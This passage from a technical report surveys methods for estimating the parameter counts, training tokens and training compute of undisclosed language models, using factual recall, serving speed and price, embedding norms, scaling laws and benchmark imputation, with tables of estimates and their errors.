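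The book test appears less sensitive to refusals. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 7 points below Claude 3.5 Haiku on Li's questions, which would give it just over a third as many parameters, but Nikolić gives it a higher bound, 49 billion parameters against 35 billion for 3.5 Haiku. A developer could still defeat the method by training a model to forget the famous texts, for instance over copyright concerns. Nikolić also excludes models whose reasoning customers can't turn off, because extra reasoning could raise the scores, and this leaves out several leading systems.

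### Speed and price

Before anyone tried these memory tests, researchers estimated hidden sizes from how quickly providers served models and how much they charged. To produce a token, a chip has to read the weights from memory and then do the arithmetic. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time this takes for the simplest case, a dense model on one chip with short prompts. It is the longer of two times:

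- reading: bytes per weight × parameters ÷ memory speed
- arithmetic: 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed

A chip that reads 3 terabytes a second takes 20 milliseconds to read the 60 gigabytes of weights in a model with 30 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. It reads them once per token for the whole batch of requests it handles together, so each user gets at most 50 tokens a second. An observer who knows the chip and the number format can reverse the calculation and get the 30 billion parameters from the speed.

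A provider can change the estimate without changing the model's size. Storing each weight in 1 byte instead of 2 (quantisation) doubles the speed, so the model looks like one with 15 billion parameters. Splitting the model over two chips has nearly the same effect. Requests in a batch share one reading of the weights, so a provider with few customers and so small batches pays more per token for the same model. The price also includes a margin of unknown size.

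Erdil compared a slightly fuller version of this calculation with real services for Llama 3 8B and 70B. The best speeds were within about 2x of the predicted maximum, and prices were less than twice the cost of renting the chips. Many companies compete to host these open models, whereas the only seller of a model can charge much more than cost.

Erdil had applied the approach to closed models in December 2024. At the time, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, compared with at most 55 tokens a second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply a provider could serve scaled-down copies of GPT-4 on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. A copy about an eighth of the size matched GPT-4o. He assumed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI did not disclose, and so put GPT-4o at around 200 billion. He judged that this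 could easily be off by a factor of 2. He put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and more expensive, at around 400 billion.

Memory tests give similar figures for GPT-4o. Li's formula estimates about 390 billion parameters from its score of 65.4%, with a range of about 120 billion to 1.2 trillion, and Nikolić's lower bound is 111 billion. Both results are compatible with a model of 200 billion parameters, but their ranges are wide enough to fit many other sizes.

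Price can be a poor guide to parameter count even among models from a single host. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that Fireworks charged $0.88 per million output tokens for Qwen3-235B-A22B in June 2025 and $0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B, although the Qwen model has more than three times as many total parameters and less than a third as many active ones. Speed also varies with demand. *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) found that heavy load made some providers' responses take up to twice as long.

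On the same hardware, speed depends mostly on the number of active parameters. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that on one laptop, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 3 billion active parameters, finished a typical task of 500 items in about 5 minutes, while Gemma 4 31B, a dense model of almost the same total size, took about 29. The relationship is weaker in a data centre, because requests in a large batch use different experts, so the chips read more of the model's total weights at each step.

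### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, factual recall tracks total parameters more closely than active ones, because each expert has its own weights and can store its own facts. A question about Norway may use only a few experts and one about a Russian river may use others, so a test with many questions draws on the whole model.

Among the 41 open mixture-of-experts models in Li's calibration set, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. The critics pointed out that this gap overstates the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, which is too narrow a range to explain much of the variation. In the first version's data, the median fold error was 1.49x with total parameters and 1.69x with active ones.

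Nikolić's results show the same pattern. The last column below gives the size of the dense model that would have memorised the famous texts equally well. Nikolić halves this figure to get a lower bound.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Estimate from famous texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 424B | 424 billion | 47 billion | 141 billion |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B | 300 billion | 47 billion | 89 billion |
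| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 156 billion |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 90 billion |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 64 billion |

All five estimates are between the model's active and total parameter counts. Baidu's two ERNIE models have the same number of active parameters, but the one with more total parameters has memorised more facts. Qwen3.5 397B has memorised more than either, with about a third as many active parameters.

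Nikolić argues that a mixture-of-experts model can't remember more than a dense model with the same total parameter count, so an estimate based on dense models is a safe minimum. Li's data give some reason to doubt this. In his fits, mixture-of-experts models score 2 to 4 points higher than dense models of the same total size, which is roughly how dense models 1.4 to 1.8 times their size would score. Halving the estimate would cover that gap, and none of Nikolić's 16 bounds was too high.

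The compute formula uses active parameters, so a correct estimate of total parameters may not settle whether a model crossed a threshold. Suppose a verifier correctly estimates from factual recall that a hidden model has 1 trillion total parameters, and knows that its developer pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens. If the model is dense, pretraining took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above both the European and Californian thresholds. If it has the same ratio of total to active parameters as Trinity Large, about 31 to 1, pretraining took 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below both.

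A lower bound on total parameters doesn't give a lower bound on compute, because a very large model can have few active parameters. The verifier needs separate evidence of the active count. If an API returns probabilities, the verifier may be able to estimate the model's width from them, which can narrow the range of possible active counts. Serving speed can narrow it further if the verifier knows the provider's hardware, number format and batch size.

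## Estimating how many tokens a model was trained on

A verifier who has the weights still needs the number of training tokens to use the standard compute formula. No published method appears to recover this number from a finished model with an error measured on models whose training history is known. Researchers have rules of thumb, which can be wrong by a factor of hundreds, and methods that measure related quantities, such as how common one token was in the training data compared with others.

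### Tokens per parameter

The best-known rule of thumb comes from a 2022 DeepMind study of how to split a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) summarises the study's finding that the number of training tokens should double whenever the model's size doubles and be about 20 times the parameter count. The rule is named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

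For a model with 8 billion parameters, the rule gives 160 billion tokens and 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP. But Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, according to *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, which took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 225 times as much. DatologyAI trained its model of the same size on 1 trillion tokens, so only Qwen3-8B exceeds the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

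The rule fails because it minimises only the cost of training. A developer with many customers also pays to run the model, and a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a large one trained briefly. The figures below come from the same two papers.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 8B | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 125 |
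| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | 351 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 |
| LFM-2.5-1.2B | 1.17 billion | 28 trillion | 24,000 |

All of these are well above 20 tokens per parameter, but the rule isn't a safe minimum. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its 175 billion parameters.

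Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same 36 trillion tokens, which suggests that a verifier should guess the token count directly instead of guessing the ratio of tokens to parameters. Across the 15 models that DatologyAI lists, tokens per active parameter vary by a factor of about 190, while token counts vary by a factor of 36. A guess of 6 trillion tokens would be within 6x for all 15. This is only weak evidence that the guess would work for other models, because DatologyAI chose these for its own comparison and most of them are small. If a developer has disclosed the token count of one model, that count is probably a better guess for its other models released at the same time.

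A range of 1 to 36 trillion training tokens is sometimes narrow enough to tell whether a model crossed a compute threshold. At 36 trillion tokens, a model needs about 46 billion active parameters to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a much smaller model probably didn't reach it in pretraining. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is harder to apply, because a model would cross it with 4.6 billion active parameters at 36 trillion tokens but would need 167 billion at 1 trillion. For any model between those sizes, the verifier needs a better estimate of the token count.

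### Inverting a scaling law

One candidate is to work backwards from how well the model predicts text. The usual measure is loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The DeepMind researchers fitted a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

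The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as it trains on more tokens. A verifier with the weights knows N and can measure the loss, which leaves D:

D = (410.7 / (loss − 1.69 − 406.4 / N^0.34))^(1/0.28).

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the first two terms add up to 1.865. In the formula, any loss above that comes from limited training text. The table shows what happens if the verifier measures the loss as 0.02 too low, an error of about 1%.

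| True tokens | Loss under the formula | Estimate if the measured loss is 0.02 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 2.164 | 205 billion |
| 1 trillion | 2.044 | 1.5 trillion |
| 15 trillion | 1.949 | 40 trillion |
| 36 trillion | 1.930 | 132 trillion |

The method works acceptably for a model trained according to the Chinchilla rule but poorly for a modern one. At 15 trillion tokens, the third term is only 0.084, so a small error in anything else outweighs it.

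The errors in practice are much larger than 0.02. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 to data reconstructed from the DeepMind study and put the first constant at 1.82 instead of 1.69. With their constants, a model of 8 billion parameters can't get below a loss of about 1.99 however long it trains. The formula therefore has no solution for a measured loss of 1.95, which corresponds to 15 trillion tokens under the original constants.

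The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also affects the estimate because loss is an average per token. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, found that a token of English web text covers 4.43 bytes on average in Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and 4.68 in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. If two models with these tokenizers predicted the same text equally well, the second would have a loss per token almost 6% higher, for example 2.06 instead of 1.95, which would reduce the formula's estimate from 15 trillion tokens to about 750 billion. The verifier can correct for the tokenizer by measuring loss per byte, but the formula's constants come from DeepMind's own tokenizer and private corpus, so the correction would have to match those too.

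Better data lowers the loss without any more tokens. DatologyAI trained a set of models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each, half English and half another language, and changed only the data. Curating the English half raised benchmark scores in the other language by 3.9% on average, relative to uncurated data, and curating both halves raised them by 16.9%. A verifier who assumed uncurated data would wrongly conclude that the best models had trained on more tokens.

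The optimiser, the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights, has a similar effect. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that an optimiser called Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, the usual choice, to reach the same result. A formula fitted on models trained with AdamW would therefore give about twice the true token count for a model trained with Muon.

Even the parameter count N is ambiguous. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) leaves the embedding matrix out of N because this gives a cleaner fit. Llama-3.1-8B has about a billion parameters in its embedding tables, and leaving them out of N when the formula was fitted with them included would raise an estimate of 15 trillion training tokens to about 22 trillion. The ambiguity is worse for mixture-of-experts models. For Trinity Large, the second term of the formula is 0.15 if N is the active parameters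 and 0.05 if it is the total, a difference larger than the entire contribution of its 17 trillion training tokens.

The verifier could reduce these problems by fitting a new formula to models trained with similar data, tokenizer and optimiser, but a verifier who knew those details would probably also know the token count. Post-training adds another error, because a chat model's loss on ordinary text differs from that of the pretrained checkpoint, which the developer may not have released.

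### Embedding rows as a gauge of exposure

The embedding matrix provides more direct evidence. Each token's row in it starts out random. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) explains that the model's errors can change a token's row in the input matrix only if the token appears in the batch, the text used for one training step. If a token never appears, its row keeps its starting values, or shrinks if the developer uses weight decay, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at every step.

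Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this to find under-trained tokens, which are in the vocabulary but almost absent from the training text. They arise because developers often build the tokenizer from one dataset and train the model on another. Prompts containing such tokens can make a model produce garbage. The best-known such token is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. For most models, Land and Bartolo measured the length, or norm, of each row in the input matrix and treated the shortest as suspicious. For models that use one matrix for both input and output, they measured how close each row was to the average of the rows for tokens known to be unused.

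Land and Bartolo checked their method on OLMo v1.7 7B, an open model whose developer gave them its token counts. The measurements tracked the number of times each token appeared in the first pass over the training data, across ten orders of magnitude. They then tested whether the model could repeat the 993 tokens with the most extreme readings, and it failed on 175. Testing all 49,575 tokens found only 16 more failures.

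Zhang, Tong and colleagues used the same signal to estimate how often Qwen3.8-27B was trained on each of the 256 single-byte tokens, which the tokenizer uses to spell out characters that have no token of their own. Their method has three steps.

1. Set the zero. Qwen3.8's matrix has 248,320 rows but its tokenizer uses only 248,077. The other 243 are padding that no text can ever reach. Their median length is 0.228, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens.
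2. Calibrate. The researchers tokenised 540 MB of public text in 33 languages and weighted it by a guess at Alibaba's mix of web text, code, mathematics and other sources. This gave each ordinary token's share of the corpus. The typical row length rises from 0.78 for tokens that make up about 1 in 180 million to 1.11 for those that make up about 1 in 5,600.
3. Read off the unknowns. For each byte token, they found the ordinary tokens whose row length was within 0.01 of its own and took the median of their shares.

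The zero point is convincing because, in all four models that the group examined, the same 13 byte values have rows far shorter than those of trained tokens, and these are exactly the values that can never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. The gauge was also more sensitive than the 540 MB sample, in which three valid byte values never appeared. Their row lengths of 0.70 to 0.95 in Qwen3.8-27B show that the model had trained on them.

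The readings for other bytes are less reliable. For the valid bytes that appear only when the tokenizer splits a character, the table compares the median share read from the weights with the median share estimated from public text.

| Model | Untrained reference rows | Share at which the curve turns down | Reading from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 3 | none visible | 1.1x too low |
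| Qwen3.8-27B | 243 | about 1 in 10,000 | 4x too low |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 243 | about 1 in 100,000 | 52x too low |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 478 | about 1 in 100,000 | 60x too low |

The large errors occur because row length rises with token frequency up to a point and then falls, so a single length can correspond to a rare token or a very common one. In the last two models, the bytes are on the falling side of this calibration curve, and the method underestimates their frequency. The two Qwen models share a vocabulary, but their curves peak at different frequencies, so a verifier can't reuse one model's curve for another.

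The agreement within 4x is also between two estimates, not between an estimate and the true value, because nobody outside Alibaba knows the real mix of Qwen3.8's training text. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tried six mixes. Their estimate of the share of split-character bytes changed by less than 2x across the mainstream mixes, but it tripled when a tenth of the text was in rare scripts.

The relationship between a token's frequency and the length of its embedding row varies by model. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examined OLMo-1B after 20 billion training tokens. The input rows were still close to their initial lengths, while the output rows were longer for more frequent tokens up to about 10,000 occurrences and shorter beyond that. In GPT-2, many of the longest output rows belong to rare tokens, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head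 Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens generally have shorter rows. Before estimating token counts from row lengths, a verifier has to work out which matrix is informative and whether its longer rows indicate frequent or rare tokens.

### Why a share is not a total

The calibration curve uses shares, so even a perfect reading gives only a token's share of the training text. The median split-character byte in Qwen3.8 appears about 19 million times per trillion training tokens. Zhang and colleagues multiply this by 36 trillion to get a count of about 680 million. But 36 trillion is Alibaba's figure for the previous generation, Qwen3, and the company has not disclosed a total for Qwen3.8. If the true total were 10 trillion, the count would be 190 million, and the error would not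 show up in the calculation.

The padding rows might offer another way to estimate the total. Weight decay multiplies an unused row by a number slightly below 1 at every step, so the row's final length depends on the number of steps. With a decay setting of 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0001, each step removes one part in 100,000, and 100,000 steps leave 37% of the original length. The verifier would then multiply the number of steps by the batch size and the context length to get the total number of tokens. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses this product in its formula for estimating how many passes a developer made over a dataset. For the Pythia models, 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each give 300 billion tokens.

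No one seems to have tested this method on a model of unknown history. Doing so would require the starting length, decay setting, learning rates and batch size. The developer chooses these values, and they aren't recorded in the weights. Some models lack the signal entirely. Land and Bartolo report that the first version of OLMo used no weight decay and that Pythia's training code applied decay only to weights in use. In MiniCPM5, the unused rows of the input matrix are exactly zero.

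Rare words might offer another way to estimate the number of training tokens. Papadimitriou and Prince compared 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B and found that the most frequent words lose all trace of their random starting values, while rarer words still have some at the end of training. Longer training should erase these traces from rarer and rarer words, so how rare a word must be to keep them could indicate how many tokens the model was trained on. But detecting the traces required checkpoints from the start of training, which the developers had published and which a verifier with only a finished model wouldn't have.

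### Spectra, norms and memorised strings

Other statistics come from the layers between the embedding matrices. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney have shown that the singular values of well-trained layers tend to follow a power law, and that its exponent can rank related models by quality without any test data. But quality depends on the architecture and the data as well as the amount of training, and their method does not convert the exponent into a token count.

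The closest thing to a token count is an estimate of how many images a model was fine-tuned on. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) makes this estimate for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, when it has been fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small extra matrices. The researchers fine-tuned more than 2,000 copies on known numbers of images and recorded the singular values of each extra matrix. For a new model, the method finds the known copy with the most similar singular values at each layer, then takes the most common dataset size across layers. It chose the right size 92% of the time from five options between 1 and 1,000 images, and 69% of the time when the options were 1 to 6 images.

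A verifier needs to know how much compute went into training, but this method estimates the number of images in the dataset. In the main experiments, the copies trained for the same number of steps whatever the size of the dataset, so training on one image used as much compute as training on 1,000. The method detects how varied the images are, because a model that sees a few images over and over overfits and its extra matrices grow larger. Adding mirror images of the training pictures cut accuracy from 86% to 60% in the range of 1 to 50 images.

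The method also needs many similar models whose training history is known, and it measures only what fine-tuning added. An equivalent method for pretraining would require training many large models on trillions of tokens each. Salama and colleagues leave pretraining to future work.

Two other methods use the weights of fine-tuned models to infer what the data was, but not how much of it the model processed. *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in the fine-tuning data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) selects public documents that would train a similar model.

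The text a model has memorised could in principle help a verifier estimate how many tokens it was trained on. Long training may partly explain why Li's formula overestimated the size of Llama 3.1 70B. A verifier with the weights already knows the model's size, so unusually good recall for that size might indicate a high token count. But no one appears to have converted excess recall into a number of tokens. That would require knowing how often each string occurred in the corpus and how many times the developer trained on the corpus.

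### Repeated and synthetic text

The token count in the compute formula includes repeated passes over the same text. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that two of the Pythia models each processed about 300 billion tokens. That was just under one pass, or epoch, for models trained on the original version of the Pile, a public collection of text, and about one and a half for those trained on a version with duplicates removed, which has 207 billion tokens. The compute was the same in both cases. A verifier who identified the deduplicated corpus and assumed a single pass would underestimate the compute by almost a third. For the unnamed model in the European Commission's example, assuming a single pass would make the estimate 164 times too low.

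Repetition would affect each possible gauge differently. A token's embedding row changes every time the token appears, so repeats count in full, as they do in the compute formula. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text lower loss nearly as much as new data, after which the benefit drops quickly. Inverting a scaling law would therefore underestimate the token count for a model trained on dozens of passes. The spectra Salama and colleagues measured reflect distinct images, so they would miss the repeats.

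A verifier also cannot cap the token count by estimating how much text exists, because models can write more. DatologyAI, for example, had models rephrase web pages for its corpus. Rephrased text repeats no strings, but it may state the same facts many times in different words. Tests for memorised strings would miss this repetition, although training on a rephrased page takes as much compute as training on a new page of equal length.

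## Estimating training compute from capability

A verifier who can't count a model's parameters or tokens can try to estimate training compute from what the model can do. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so a high score suggests a lot of compute. The method needs only benchmark scores, which developers often publish, and not weights or logits. Epoch AI has used it to fill gaps in its database, including for several OpenAI and Anthropic models. But a score also depends on how well the developer used the compute.

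### Actual and effective compute

Actual compute is the number of operations a developer performed, which is what the laws count. Effective compute is the number that a fixed reference recipe (a particular architecture, dataset and training method) would need to reach the same ability. The ratio between them is the developer's efficiency:

effective compute = efficiency × actual compute.

A benchmark score is evidence of effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training recipe. If the reference recipe needs 4 × 10^25 FLOP to reach some score and a newer recipe needs 10^25, the newer recipe has an efficiency of 4. To get actual compute, the verifier has to divide effective compute by this efficiency, which nobody outside the company can observe.

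Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that a large share of efficiency gains comes from better training data, including data generated by other models, and not only from better algorithms. He cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of the compute. A verifier who estimated DistilBERT's compute from its ability would get roughly BERT's figure, which is about 30 times too high.

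### Epoch AI's imputation

Epoch calls its method imputation. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page and its list of the largest models describe four steps.

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for models of known compute and for the hidden model.
2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores of the known models. Scores stay low at first, climb as compute grows, then flatten near full marks.
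3. Find the point on each curve that matches the hidden model's score and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of these readings.

In its simplest form, the curve and its inversion are

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(z − z₀)))

z = z₀ + ln(score / (1 − score)) / β,

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, z₀ is its value at a score of 50%, and β sets the steepness.

Epoch also kept only the known models that were at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, meaning they scored above a curve fitted to Llama 3 alone. The hidden models were leading products of 2024, and Epoch thought they were probably more efficient than Llama 3. Including older, less efficient models would have made the estimates too high.

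A rough version with one benchmark shows how much this matters. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. Epoch AI found that above 10^24 FLOP, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% after 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With that model as the fixed point,

compute ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 × 10^((score − 51) / 12).

The table applies this formula to five models and compares the results with Epoch's estimates from training details.

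| Model | Released | GPQA score | Compute from the score | Epoch's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 33% | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 17x too low |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 34% | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8x too low |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 42% | 6.8 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 7x too high |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 35% | 1.8 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.2x too low |
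| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 45% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5x too high |

The formula works for Llama 3.1 70B, which shares a training recipe with the fixed point. It badly underestimates the compute of the two oldest models, whose developers got less capability out of each operation, and overestimates that of DeepSeek-V2, whose developer got more. Measurement noise adds further error. Epoch's standard error for the 405B model's score is about 3 points, enough to change an estimate by 1.8x.

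Using many benchmarks and a better calibration set improves the estimates. Epoch AI tested the full method by leaving out models of known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1x to 5.0x. The most accurate estimate in its table was 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2, which actually used 3.0 × 10^24, and the least accurate was 4.6 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24.

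An average error of 2.2x is good for a method that uses only public scores, but the test covered only a handful of models, all with open weights. The models whose compute needs estimating are closed. The "true" figures were also mostly calculated with the standard formula, which people apply inconsistently. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, plots several models by compute and notes that the figures count different training stages. One model's figure covers a single late stage, and another's assumes the same token count as the previous generation.

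The method may have missed by more than its average error on GPT-4.5. Epoch imputed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times its figure for GPT-4. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* takes as given that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and finds its scores in line with, or slightly above, a curve through Meta's Llama 3 models. If the tenfold figure is right, Epoch's estimate is too low by a factor of about three. The two analyses use similar reasoning and calibrate on largely the same model family, so their disagreement is a fair sign of how much such estimates can vary.

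Errors of this size can change whether a model appears to exceed a legal threshold. Epoch's list, compiled around mid-2025, includes seven closed models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP whose compute it estimated entirely or mainly from benchmarks. If each estimate were 5x too high, only GPT-4.5 of the seven would still be above the threshold. Epoch labels these estimates low-precision and warns users to exclude them from any study of how benchmarks relate to compute, because the estimates already assume such a relationship.

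### How quickly a calibration goes out of date

Among models trained with the same recipe, compute and ability are strongly linked. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy follows training compute predictably. The relationship changes across recipes because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. A verifier who applies last year's curve to this year's models will therefore overestimate their training compute.

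Estimates of the speed vary enormously. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then modelled ability as

ability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the recipe. They measured k on three generations of Llama models, each a family that shared one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The three generations gave very different values of k, and the estimate ranges from 4x with Llama 2 to 20x with Llama 3.1.

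Aaron Scher used a more direct method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of ability, he fitted a line through every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. On a weighted average of the lines, the compute needed falls 60x a year. The median is 16x, and his overall guess is 20x. These figures measure how fast followers catch up with a leader's ability, which they may do partly by training on the leader's outputs. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low extreme, with 1.6x a year when data and model size are held fixed.

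If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a calibration that is t years old overestimates compute by a factor of g^t. The last two columns below show the results.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range given | Overestimate after 6 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6x | | 1.3x | 2.6x |
| Epoch's 2024 study of pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | 1.7x | 9x |
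| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 1x to 50x | 2.4x | 36x |
| Anson Ho's best guess, with post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x | 3.2x | 100x |
| Scher's overall guess | 20x | 2x to 200x | 4.5x | 400x |

At 6x a year, the drift alone exceeds the method's 2.2x average error after about five months, and at 3x after nearly nine. The rows measure somewhat different things, so a verifier can't average them, and the choice of row matters more than anything in the curve fitting. Epoch declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because Google released it later than the other models, and drift would probably have made the estimate too high.

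A correction for age may also need to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from older LSTM networks to Transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data. The benefits of both changes grow with compute. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds in general, a correction measured on small models would be wrong for large ones. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the 88% figure involves extrapolating to 10^23, so these results are too uncertain to supply the correction itself.

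Models released at about the same time can use very different amounts of compute to reach similar capability. Anson Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around 5x less compute. The gap more likely reflects differences between the two developers than a month of progress, which would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year. Correcting for release date would therefore not remove it. Differences in training data can have a similar effect. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) held the architecture, tokenizer and training procedure fixed and found clear differences between models trained on different datasets. Its best small model came close to the performance of the published SmolLM2-1.7B with much less estimated compute, although that comparison wasn't controlled.

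### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch doesn't impute training compute for these reasoning models. These models use extra compute each time they answer, so their scores may relate differently to training compute. A provider can also let users choose how long the model reasons, which would give the same weights several scores and so several compute estimates for a single training run.

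Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute by about 10x without losing performance. For example, suppose OpenAI had spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, it could match that performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The reduction varies by benchmark, and Epoch had limited data.

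Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5, although the exact figures are uncertain. It says OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, partly because scaling up the new techniques on a larger one would have required time and experiments that OpenAI could not spare. Epoch's comparison counts only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included.

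Ho and colleagues' scale puts GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. Their average k converts that difference into compute:

e^((2.65 − 2.09) / 0.168) ≈ 28.

A verifier who assumed that both models came from the same training recipe would conclude that GPT-5 took 28 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. The highest value of k would give 16 times, and the lowest 106 times. Multiplying Epoch's imputed figure for GPT-4.5 by 28 gives 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. This is close to the 10^27 FLOP that GPT-5 would have needed for pretraining if OpenAI had kept scaling up by about 100x per generation, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If Epoch is right, GPT-5 actually took less compute than GPT-4.5.

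### Scores that are too high or too low

Inversion also fails at the ends of the curve. Suppose a benchmark's sigmoid runs from 0 to 100% and, at its midpoint, rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, which makes β about 0.48. The effect of a one-point error on the compute estimate then depends strongly on the score.

| True score | Measured score | Error in estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
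| 50% | 51% | 1.2x |
| 95% | 94% | 2.5x |
| 99% | 98% | 29x |

The formula gives no finite compute estimate for a score of 100%. In practice the ceiling may be lower, because some benchmarks contain faulty questions. A verifier who doesn't know where the ceiling is can't tell a model near it from one far beyond it. Scores near chance are also almost useless for estimating compute. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do little better than guessing.

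Ho and colleagues built their combined scale partly because most benchmarks saturate within years or months. As models near the top score on easier tests, harder ones can still distinguish between them. But the scale reduces ability to one number, so the compute estimate for a specialised model depends on which tests the verifier includes. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted and worse on one that uses images.

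Scores for models of a given size have also risen much faster on some benchmarks than on others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that only the best 2% of open models exceed, given their size and release date. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that score rose from 3% among the earliest models in the data to 94% among the latest on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Because a small model can now get nearly full marks on the MATH problems, a high mathematics score is poor evidence of a large training run. Knowledge tests are better evidence, which fits Li's finding that factual recall at a fixed size barely improved over time.

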